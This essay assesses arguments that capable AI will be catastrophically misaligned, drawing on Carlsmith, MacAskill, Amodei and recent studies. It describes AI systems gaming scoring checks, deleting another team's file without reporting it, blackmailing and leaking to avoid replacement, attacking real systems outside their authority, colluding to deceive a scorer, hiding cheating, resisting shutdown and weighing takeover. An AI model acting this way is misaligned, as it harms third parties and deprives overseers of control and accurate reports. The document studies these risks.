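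Competence makes the first premise more plausible, because harder work puts an AI in situations less like those in its training, and a more capable AI is better at recognising when it is being tested. But competence does not determine whether the ministry's AI wants fewer sick people or lower figures.

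## How wrong a goal must be to cause catastrophe

Suppose the health ministry's AI does end up with the goal of lowering malaria figures. In the district where it narrows the reporting rules, 600 more people fall ill than if it had chosen bed nets, and the ministry may not find out for years. This is a serious failure, and some of those people might die. But the country still has its government and nearly all of its population. A defender of the argument could answer that a more powerful AI would go further, perhaps by stopping the ministry from ever restoring the old rules. That may be true, but we can't infer it from the wrong goal alone.

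### Imperfect and catastrophic misalignment

In a short 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that he thought there was plenty of evidence that today's AIs are imperfectly aligned, meaning that they don't always try to do what their developers or users intended, but very little evidence of catastrophic misalignment. He complained that Yudkowsky and Soares present evidence of imperfect alignment as if it were evidence of catastrophic misalignment.

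If developers can't stop a chatbot from flattering people, their methods are imprecise, and imprecise methods could also produce something worse. But the flattery is evidence only that the methods are imprecise. Whether they will lead to catastrophe depends on how far the AI's goals are from the intended ones and how large that difference must be to cause one.

MacAskill disputes the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain, but he has called the risk of AI takeover enormously important. He has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at between 1% and 10%, depending on what one counts.

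Bensinger replied that alignment needn't be perfect, but a superintelligence would have to do roughly what we want even in cases nobody had anticipated, because AIs find new and better options as they become more capable. He expects its goals to be a mess of partly conflicting drives that happened to produce nice-looking results in training. He thinks developers might make those goals sturdier in some respects, but doubts they would do so in every respect that matters.

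Bensinger compares gradual progress in AI to giving a general one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but at some point the general becomes able to stage a coup, and tests from before that point won't reliably show what he will do after it. This is a good reason not to take much comfort from the mild faults of today's AIs, but it gives no reason to think that the general wants a coup, and plenty of generals who could stage one never do. MacAskill responded by asking how Bensinger could be so confident that no alignment work would be enough, including work done with the help of AIs close to human level.

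A defender could argue that training will miss the intended goal by a wide margin, or that even a narrow miss would be fatal. Yudkowsky used to emphasise the danger of narrow misses. In a recent remark that Carlsmith quotes, he says the book doesn't rely on this idea because, with current technology, we are "not likely to get that kind of close miss". He expects AIs to learn some parts of the goal roughly correctly in training, then pursue them to extremes that look nothing like what developers hoped for. That prediction depends on the arguments about training. The claim about narrow misses still matters because, if it is true, even fairly good alignment methods would not save us.

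### Why a small omission could be fatal

Yudkowsky argued in his essay *Value is Fragile* that an AI's goal could be nearly right and still lead to catastrophe. One of his examples, which *IABIED Book Review* quotes, is an AI that has every human value except concern for conscious experience. It might fill the universe with machines that make real discoveries, with nobody there to enjoy them. Most of us would think that this future had lost almost everything worth having.

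Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled the idea mathematically in 2020. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the AI's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one feature generally means giving up some of another. As the AI improves the features in its objective, the person may benefit at first, because some improvements take little away from the other features. But as long as any resources support a feature that the objective leaves out, the AI can do better on its objective by moving them, so it eventually drives that feature to its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out the conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad.

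The conditions matter, as a small example shows. Suppose a ministry has 100 units of money to divide between malaria control, *a*, and clean water, *b*. It starts with 50 units for each. An AI that sees only *a* moves everything to malaria control. How much the country loses depends on how the two goods combine:

| Value to the country | With 50 and 50 | With 100 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 100 | 100 |
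| √*a* + √*b* | 14.1 | 10 |
| min(*a*, *b*), the smaller of the two | 50 | 0 |
| ln *a* + ln *b* | 7.8 | Falls without limit as *b* nears 0 |

The AI makes the same mistake in every row. In the top row, a unit of one good always makes up for a unit of the other, so the country loses nothing. With square roots, each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and the country loses about 29% of the value it had. If value depends on whichever good is scarcer, the country loses all of it. With logarithms, the result is like the worst case in the theorem, because no amount of malaria control can make up for losing the last of the water.

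So to get from an incomplete goal to a catastrophe, we need the premise that the goal leaves out something essential, which no surplus of anything else can replace. This premise is plausible for survival, since people need air, water, food and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, and extra food doesn't help someone who can't breathe. But developers are unlikely to leave out air. They are more likely to leave out something like privacy or variety, whose loss might make life much worse without killing anybody.

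The harm from an error in the AI's goal also depends on the goal's shape. Suppose the AI gives clean water only 90% of the weight it should have, and the country's welfare depends entirely on whichever is scarcer, clean water or malaria control. If the AI's goal is *a* + 0.9*b*, a unit of money always does more for the goal when it goes to malaria control. The AI therefore spends nothing on water, as if it didn't know about it, and welfare falls from 50 to 0. If the goal is √*a* + 0.9√*b*, the best division is about 55 to 45, and welfare falls only from 50 to 45.

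The example also gives the AI control of the whole budget. If it controlled only 10 of the 100 units, and 5 of those had been going to water, it could at worst move those 5 to malaria, leaving 55 units for malaria and 45 for water. A catastrophe requires an AI that has enough power to move nearly everything and keeps optimising until it has done so.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. Developers can have the AI take account of the whole state of the world, for instance by leaving alone whatever its objective does not mention, or people can update the objective as the AI works. If the ministry checked the accounts after the AI had moved 10 units, water would still have 40, and the ministry could add water to the objective before much harm was done. This second remedy depends on the premise about control, because the AI would have to let the ministry change its objective, and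 an AI that cared only about *a* would have a reason to prevent that.

### How much people's values differ

In a 2022 list of counterarguments to the case for AI risk, Katja Grace of AI Impacts questioned the claim that an AI whose values narrowly missed human values would cause catastrophe. She pointed out that people's values differ, and would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection. Human values therefore cover a region, not a single point. If an AI's values fell within that region, you would have no more reason to fear a future shaped by the AI than one shaped by another person.

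Carlsmith agrees that the usual arguments for fragility would also apply to slight differences between two people's values, or between one person's values at 20 and at 60. He adds that a defender could reply that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from each other. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson raises the case of our descendants, whose values will drift from ours even if nobody builds a superintelligence. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard this drift as minor. One of his readers concluded that their argument proves too much.

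The argument could be right even if it proves a lot. People with different values live together tolerably well partly because none of them can rearrange the whole world to suit themselves. Your neighbour's values might be close enough to yours for you to share a street, but not for you to let her decide everything that happens from now on. The comparison with people does show that a slightly wrong goal becomes dangerous because of the power of whoever holds it, whether that is an AI or a human ruler.

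Grace also pointed to neural networks that produce pictures of human faces. Nobody gave them a complete list of what a face contains, and anyone who tried to write one could easily have left something out. Yet the networks' pictures look like faces and don't leave out the nose. Perhaps an AI could learn human values equally well from examples.

A defender can reply that producing an ordinary face is much easier than finding the image that scores highest on some measure of face-likeness. That image may exploit quirks of the measure and look nothing like a face. Carlsmith draws this contrast using cats. An image classifier can correctly label new photographs of cats even though its concept of a cat differs from ours, but he expects that producing a maximally cat-like image would require a concept closer to ours. He is unsure how to test this. Current models produce a reasonable cat when asked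 for the most cat-like image possible, but a direct search for the image a classifier scores highest might not produce one.

### AI that refuses certain actions

Carlsmith uses this contrast to argue that some kinds of AI can tolerate much more error than others. He wrote his essay shortly before joining Anthropic and speaks only for himself in it. He grants that if an AI's long-term values are slightly wrong and it optimises the future extremely hard for them, the result will be roughly worthless by human standards. He also finds it plausible that current methods give AIs strange motives, even though models learn human concepts early in training.

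But Carlsmith denies that developers need to build a "sovereign", Yudkowsky's term for an AI they would trust with the whole future. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and never "go rogue", which means that they never resist being shut down or retrained, and never take over. Such an AI is safe because it refuses certain actions, which doesn't require it to want the same future that we do.

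Refusing actions resembles labelling photographs. The AI checks whether each action it considers breaks the instructions, and rules out those that do. An honest person behaves similarly. She discards dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action in the world.

Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If caring about honesty is enough to keep an AI from using deception to gain power, the second AI will be just as safe as long as the two concepts agree whenever it actually encounters a case where lying would help it take over.

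Suppose the ministry's AI maximizes only malaria control, but must spend at least 20 units on water. It will spend 80 units on malaria and 20 on water. If training sets that limit 10% too low, it will spend 18 on water. Water then loses 2 units, compared with all 50 from a 10% error in the weights, as in the goal *a* + 0.9*b*.

Carlsmith therefore thinks the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs the claim that if certain motives keep an AI obedient, slightly different ones would probably lead it to seize power, even though it would behave identically in training. He calls this claim the fragility of corrigibility and thinks nobody has properly defended it. A corrigible AI is roughly one that accepts correction. Arguments for the fragility of value do not establish the fragility of corrigibility, because they are about what happens when an AI pushes a goal to its limit.

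A missing argument is only weak evidence that the claim is false, though. Carlsmith himself thinks it could be quite hard to ensure that an AI that behaves well when it cannot rebel will still behave well when it can. But he also thinks this change need not take the AI as far from its training as Yudkowsky and Soares assume, since developers might be able to train and test it at the level of ability it will have in use.

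Carlsmith also questions the book's step from strange motives to an attempted takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many different preferences will probably have at least one that is open-ended, meaning that a little more matter and energy would always help satisfy it. He replies that this gives the AI some reason to take over, which other motives might outweigh. It might be averse to the methods it would have to use, afraid of failing, or fairly content with what it can get by cooperating. A slight desire for more is decisive only if the AI has almost no reason not to take over.

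### An AI with perfect values

According to Carlsmith, even an AI whose long-term values were exactly right would have reason to take control. If it could do so easily, it could probably bring about a better future than humans would, since we make mistakes and fight each other. The future would then be good by our standards, but we would no longer be in charge of it.

Perfect values would arguably include respect for self-government, as the benign malaria system's goals do, but this helps prevent a takeover only if the respect takes the right form. An AI that wanted as much self-government as possible over the next thousand years might seize power today to prevent a long dictatorship later. Carlsmith describes a similar difference in attitudes to lying. Someone who wants fewer lies might tell one now to prevent five later, but someone who refuses to lie will not. The benign malaria system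 has to refuse to take over the country, even when a takeover would lead to more freedom in the long run.

So an AI with values very close to ours can still take control from us, while one with rather alien values might not, because it refuses to. This complicates the premise that a dangerous AI has harmful goals. To judge whether an AI would disempower people, we need to know what it refuses to do as well as what it is trying to achieve.

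### Long projects and the nearest permitted route

Companies will still want AIs that pursue results over months or years, and such an AI has some reason to gain power and avoid interruption. In his review of Soares's post about long tasks, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes listed three ways to avoid this problem: putting integrity first, shaping the AI's desire to finish the task, or not building AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own.

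Carlsmith gives some reasons to think AIs with limited goals are practical. A company may want an AI that plans several years ahead, but it has little commercial reason to want one that cares about every galaxy until the end of time. An AI could also pursue a distant result only because someone told it to, and stop when the instructions changed. AIs that care only about the near future could still do much useful work, such as watching other AIs for suspicious behaviour.

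The usual counter-reply is that a capable planner will find the closest permitted way to get the same result. If developers train the malaria AI never to alter the reporting rules, it might shorten the clinics' opening hours, so that fewer patients come in and the figures still fall. An AI that will not lie could mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them. Developers can forbid these tricks too, but the AI can still find others they have not thought of. Carlsmith notes that the problem would arise even for an AI with an ideal human conscience, if it had so many ways of taking over that some of them broke none of its rules.

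This is a serious problem for an AI whose integrity works like a list of banned actions. It is less serious if the AI understands and cares about the point of a rule, since shortening the opening hours would then be as unattractive as changing the reports. Developers might even be able to tell the AI to behave "corrigibly" and rely on it to recognise the loopholes. But they would have to train it to care about the purpose of the instruction, and a good score in training would not prove that they had succeeded.

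Giving the rules the right weight is also difficult. An AI that dislikes lying only a little will lie when enough is at stake. But if developers make the rule absolute, the AI may refuse any action that carries a tiny risk of breaking it, and become useless. Carlsmith expects that developers will have to find a balance. A rule could also stop constraining the AI if the AI came to understand the world in new terms, much as a rule stated in the language of Newton's physics might become unclear to a physicist who thinks in terms of quantum mechanics.

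Some defenders expect that as an AI with mixed motives reflects on them, its preferences about the future will override the others, including its scruples. Byrnes discusses this idea in *Foom and Doom 2*, and one commenter on the post said it came closest to an argument they believed. But it fits badly with the claim that agents protect their present goals. If an AI judges any change to its motives by the motives it already has, an AI that values integrity has a reason to keep valuing it.

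The strength of the counter-reply depends on how many routes to power an AI has. Suppose its scruples have a 99% chance of ruling out each route, independently of the others. If the AI has 1,000 routes, about ten will remain on average, and the chance that none remain is roughly 1 in 23,000. If it has only five, the chance that none remain is about 95%. Real scruples would not rule out routes independently, since one gap in them could leave several routes open at once. Still, developers can make an AI's scruples far more effective by limiting the routes open to it, which is why Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability than about superintelligence.

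### When a misaligned AI might cooperate

An AI with thoroughly wrong goals and a few routes to power could still decide that rebellion wasn't worth the risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AIs to dislike risk, so that misaligned ones would prefer a small, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over the universe.

Suppose an AI wants paperclips. It thinks a rebellion has a 60% chance of getting it a trillion trillion of them, and that if it cooperates, there is a 95% chance people will give it a million. If it cares only about the average number of paperclips, it will rebel. But if it values a million nearly as much as any larger number, it will cooperate, because 95% is more than 60%. The paper describes this kind of risk aversion as a broad target that developers can reward accurately, so they would not need to get it exactly right.

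MacAskill had also suggested that we might survive a superintelligence that wanted paperclips if it disliked risk and kept its promises. Bensinger answered that taking control isn't always the riskier choice for an AI, because people left in charge might threaten it, for example by building a bolder AI. He also doubts that an AI would keep its promises once it no longer needed to. The limits described in *Risk-Averse AIs* partly match his objection. Its plan will not work on an AI that is almost certain to win, though it probably would work on earlier AIs that had a real chance of losing.

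## What the behaviour of recent AI systems shows

Nobody has built an AI that could take over the world, so no experiment can show what such an AI would do. But developers and outside testers have watched many weaker AIs do difficult work, and some of those AIs have behaved badly. If competence by itself made AIs dangerous, we would expect more capable models to behave worse. If training usually left them with the wrong goals, we would expect some of them to pursue goals that nobody gave them.

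### Whether more capable models cheat more

Reward hacking, in which an AI cheats to pass the check used to score its work, as the malaria AI does when it narrows the reporting rules, is fairly easy to count. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan used 11 environments and repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

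These are some of the rates that Gray Swan and Faisal give:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
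| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models that the public can use, and they cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Newer models from the same company also cheat less than older ones. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. The rates are imprecise, as Faisal notes, and the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order of models with similar rates therefore means little, but chance cannot explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

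This is good evidence that competence and good conduct can go together. It is much weaker evidence about what competence does on its own, because a company that can train a very capable model can also put a lot of work into stopping it from cheating. Competence might raise the rate of cheating while that work lowers it by more. Companies also choose which models to release, so a public comparison will tend to miss capable models that were held back because they behave badly. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over its results in alignment tests.

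*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines whether more capable models cheat more or less often in cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, following rules about what it may attack. AISI used another language model to read the records and flag runs in which the model broke these rules. Every model AISI examined tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. AISI concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, shape this behaviour substantially. The monitoring model misses some cheating, so the true rates may be higher.

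In a later AISI test, however, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A language model simulated the whole test environment, so no action could affect a real system. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt without them. The test is too different from Gray Swan's to compare this result with the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it shows that a newer model can behave worse than its predecessors, even if there is no general trend.

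Competence also affects how much damage a given rate of cheating does. AISI points out that a more capable model may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more harmful when they succeed. A model that cheats in 5% of its runs could do far more damage running a power station than writing homework answers.

### Harder tasks and bad examples

A model's low cheating rate may also just reflect easy tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the scoring code. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses cheating only while the model can still solve the task honestly.

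If so, a stronger model could look better behaved without being any more honest. Suppose two models cheat whenever they can't find an honest solution, and never otherwise. The weaker one can solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly and the stronger one 95, so they cheat on 40% and 5% of the tasks. If the stronger model is then given 100 harder tasks, of which it can solve only 60 honestly, its rate rises to 40%, although its tendency to cheat when it can't find an honest solution hasn't changed. Companies do give stronger models harder work, and the arguments for catastrophe concern tasks at the limit of what an AI can do, so a falling rate of cheating on a fixed set of tasks is less reassuring than it looks.

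Thaman also found that the cheating rate fell by 5.7 percentage points when simple changes made the test environments harder to exploit. That was a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. This is encouraging for developers, but the changes work by removing opportunities to cheat, and a model may still cheat when it finds one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports that in 72% of the cases of cheating, the model had written out a reason for what it was doing, often treating the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

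Other agents can influence whether an agent cheats even more than the task does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

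Reading a teammate's submission does not make an agent more competent, so something other than competence must explain the difference. The results also mean that tests of agents working alone could badly underestimate how often the same models will cheat in teams. The results do not show that the agents acquired a lasting goal of cheating. An agent might copy a teammate because it takes an accepted submission as a sign of what the people in charge want, though that is less plausible when the submission is marked as rejected.

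### Whether long tasks make errors more consistent

Soares predicted that an AI able to finish long projects would keep steering towards one target. If its target is wrong, its failures should then have a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether the failures of current models do. They divided each model's error into two parts:

> Error = bias² + variance

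Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose a district needs 500 bed nets, and a ministry asks an AI for the number several times. If the answer is always 600, the error is all bias. If the answer is 400 half the time and 600 the other half, the average is right and the error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

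Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about topics such as being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so this might only show that models are less consistent on hard questions. The researchers therefore compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

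As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions stayed about as inconsistent or became slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it consistently. They predict that future AIs will more often cause something like industrial accidents than steadily pursue a wrong goal.

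A critic on LessWrong argued in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this conclusion relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent", which differs from the technical one. The technical term refers to the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't measure how large the error is. Suppose a weak model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a strong model has 1 and 9. The strong model is 90% "incoherent" and the weak one 40%, but the strong model is more accurate on average and its answers vary less. The critic also noted that as size increased, the errors of most of the models became more consistent or stayed about the same.

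One of the paper's authors agreed with some of this in a reply, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name for what they had measured, and accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein, another author, still trusts measured trends more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligent systems. That preference is reasonable when the trends measure the right thing, but these mostly don't, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may have a false belief about chemistry rather than a wrong goal.

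Inconsistent behaviour can also serve a consistent goal. The malaria AI whose goal is low figures might narrow the reporting rules in one run and shorten the clinics' opening hours in the next. Its actions would vary but the figures would fall every time, so whether we called it coherent would depend on whether we measured its actions or the figures.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge the most important limit of their results. They split bias into the model's departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what developers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, because each had a right answer. But they worry that if an objective is badly specified, the second part would dominate as models improve, because greater capability would shrink all other error. For example, an AI that becomes very good at lowering reported cases will make fewer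 random mistakes, and its only remaining error will be the difference between the number of reported cases and the number of sick people.

### Experiments on goals and character

Counting bad behaviour does not reveal what a model was trying to achieve. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic set up simulated companies in which models from several developers worked as agents with harmless business goals. The models then learned that the company planned to replace them or that its aims had changed. Many resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential documents. Some of this behaviour served the models' assigned goals, and some looked more like an attempt to avoid replacement for its own sake. The scenarios left the models few acceptable ways to protect their goals, so the results show what models may do in an extreme conflict but little about how often such conflicts will arise.

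In the same year, Jan Betley and colleagues found another way that bad behaviour can arise. They trained a model to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to some unrelated questions, including that AIs should rule over humans. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson on security. The same flawed code therefore had different effects depending on what it implied about its writer. The model seems to have learned something like a character of a kind familiar from films.

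This is evidence that narrow training can change behaviour far outside the training examples, which the agency-generalisation hypothesis also requires. But the models generalised malice, which the training examples already suggested, rather than agency. Faisal mentions later Anthropic research, from August 2026, in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. In another experiment, however, which used only reinforcement learning, models learned to cheat without becoming egregiously misaligned.

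### Reckless pursuit of an assigned task

The most detailed evidence about a model's aims comes from accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

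In July, Anthropic described three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the records and changed the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the same model that saw parts of the evidence without the preceding task were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

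Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue. It also calls the models reckless, because they kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It became much less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that it lacked permission. An internal research model stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran that part.

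Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models worked with other agents, tried to evade oversight, or had goals beyond the task the testers had assigned. The models lacked enough concern about the harm they might do while pursuing that task, or a firm enough refusal to do it. This fits Carlsmith's view that an AI's safety depends heavily on the actions it rejects. It also gives some support to defenders of the competence argument, because it shows that an AI with no strange ambition of its own can harm outsiders by pursuing an ordinary task with great persistence and too little care.

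But the argument still relies on an unstated premise about misalignment, because "too little care" describes what the models valued, not how capable they were. In Anthropic's simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while its later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, and Claude Opus 5 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on real systems. In a separate test, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

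The company also searched about 481 million records of its models' behaviour and found no other incident as severe. But only 9.2 million of those records, about 2%, contained signs of possible internet access, so in most cases the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar. The 80% figure is a better guide to what Claude Mythos 5 would do given such an opportunity.

Anthropic is judging its own products here, though it has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation. Anthropic's assessment also leaves out a separate incident that AISI reported. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that incident, but AISI had deliberately connected it. A configuration error therefore cannot fully explain such behaviour.

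### Carlsmith's reading of the incidents

Carlsmith surveyed the AI misbehaviour observed by 2025 and concluded that very little of it looked like the pursuit of alien goals. Models had deceived people, resisted shutdown and tried to copy themselves elsewhere, but mostly to complete their task, to serve a familiar goal such as being helpful or harmless, or because they had slipped into a recognisable character. He allowed that some models might have come to value survival or power for its own sake, and he warned that this could all change quickly.

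The 2026 cases mostly fit his reading. The four incidents that Anthropic assessed do, and so does one that AISI describes, in which a setup error had made a test impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, of which the most common was "overeagerness", at 43.4%, compared with 6.0% for reward hacking. Overeager agents are presumably trying to do what somebody asked, but doing too much. However, the reports are unverified, and 43.1% carry the label "other misalignment", which could cover almost anything.

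Some cases fit less well. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived people. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat while mentioning that instruction in their reasoning.

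"Completing the task" can describe two different aims. A reckless agent may deliver what the user asked for by means the user would never have approved. An agent that deceives the scorer gets a good score, but the user may get nothing of value. This agent resembles the malaria AI that lowers the reported figures. Its aim is wrong but easy for people to understand, so Carlsmith's reading still holds. Such cases support the argument that training rewards whatever looks good to the people doing the scoring. They don't show whether the agent has a lasting goal of getting high scores or just a habit of taking shortcuts when stuck.

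A model with a strange long-term goal might also be harder to catch than one that cheats. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often they had not mentioned it in their written reasoning either. Testers who miss some ordinary cheating could easily miss a goal that a model had reason to hide, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that no model has such a goal.

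Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. The complaint is fair. Models usually do what people ask, even in situations that their training did not cover, and this is evidence about alignment just as the incidents are. So far, the incidents support MacAskill's judgement that the evidence mostly points to imperfect alignment.

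### Amodei's objection

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei criticises the argument that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague idea about incentives for a proof, and that it depends on the assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". According to Amodei, researchers at Anthropic have found models to be much more complicated. Models acquire a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they first learn from, and later training mostly selects among these. Developers can also train a model in how to carry out a task, so it need not work out every method from the intended result.

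Amodei still thinks AI could be dangerous. He expects training to produce many odd behaviours, some of which will persist, and some of those will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs of science fiction, take a moral idea to a murderous extreme, or come to believe that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. It might also enjoy power for its own sake, as part of its character. He describes the danger as a combination of "intelligence, agency, coherence, and poor controllability". Poor controllability is a version of the premise that the short argument from competence leaves out, and Amodei states it openly.

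Some defenders of the older argument reply that today's models are mild because they are still fairly weak. In their view, an AI that never came to seek power would not be powerful enough to do what its developers wanted. They also argue that if somebody built a restrained AI that was powerful enough, somebody else could build a stronger one without the restraint.

Others doubt this for many kinds of work. A programming agent might understand that taking over the world would make it slightly more likely to finish its software, and still have no motive to take it over. Its training shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code gets written. Defenders answer that reasoning backwards from a desired result is extremely powerful, especially where competition is fierce and nothing limits what the winners can gain, and that this is true whatever current models are like.

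The point about rivals may well be correct, but it is about what people will choose to build, and does not make the restrained AI dangerous. The claim that mild models are merely weak is harder to assess. If every well-behaved model counts as too weak to be relevant, no model's good behaviour could count against the theory. A more useful version would predict that as models take on longer and harder work, they will seek more power than their tasks require. The higher rate of unauthorised attacks by GPT-6 Astra is some evidence for that prediction, and the improvement from Claude Mythos 5 to Claude Mythos 5.1 is some evidence against it. So far, none of these models has had a realistic chance of taking over.
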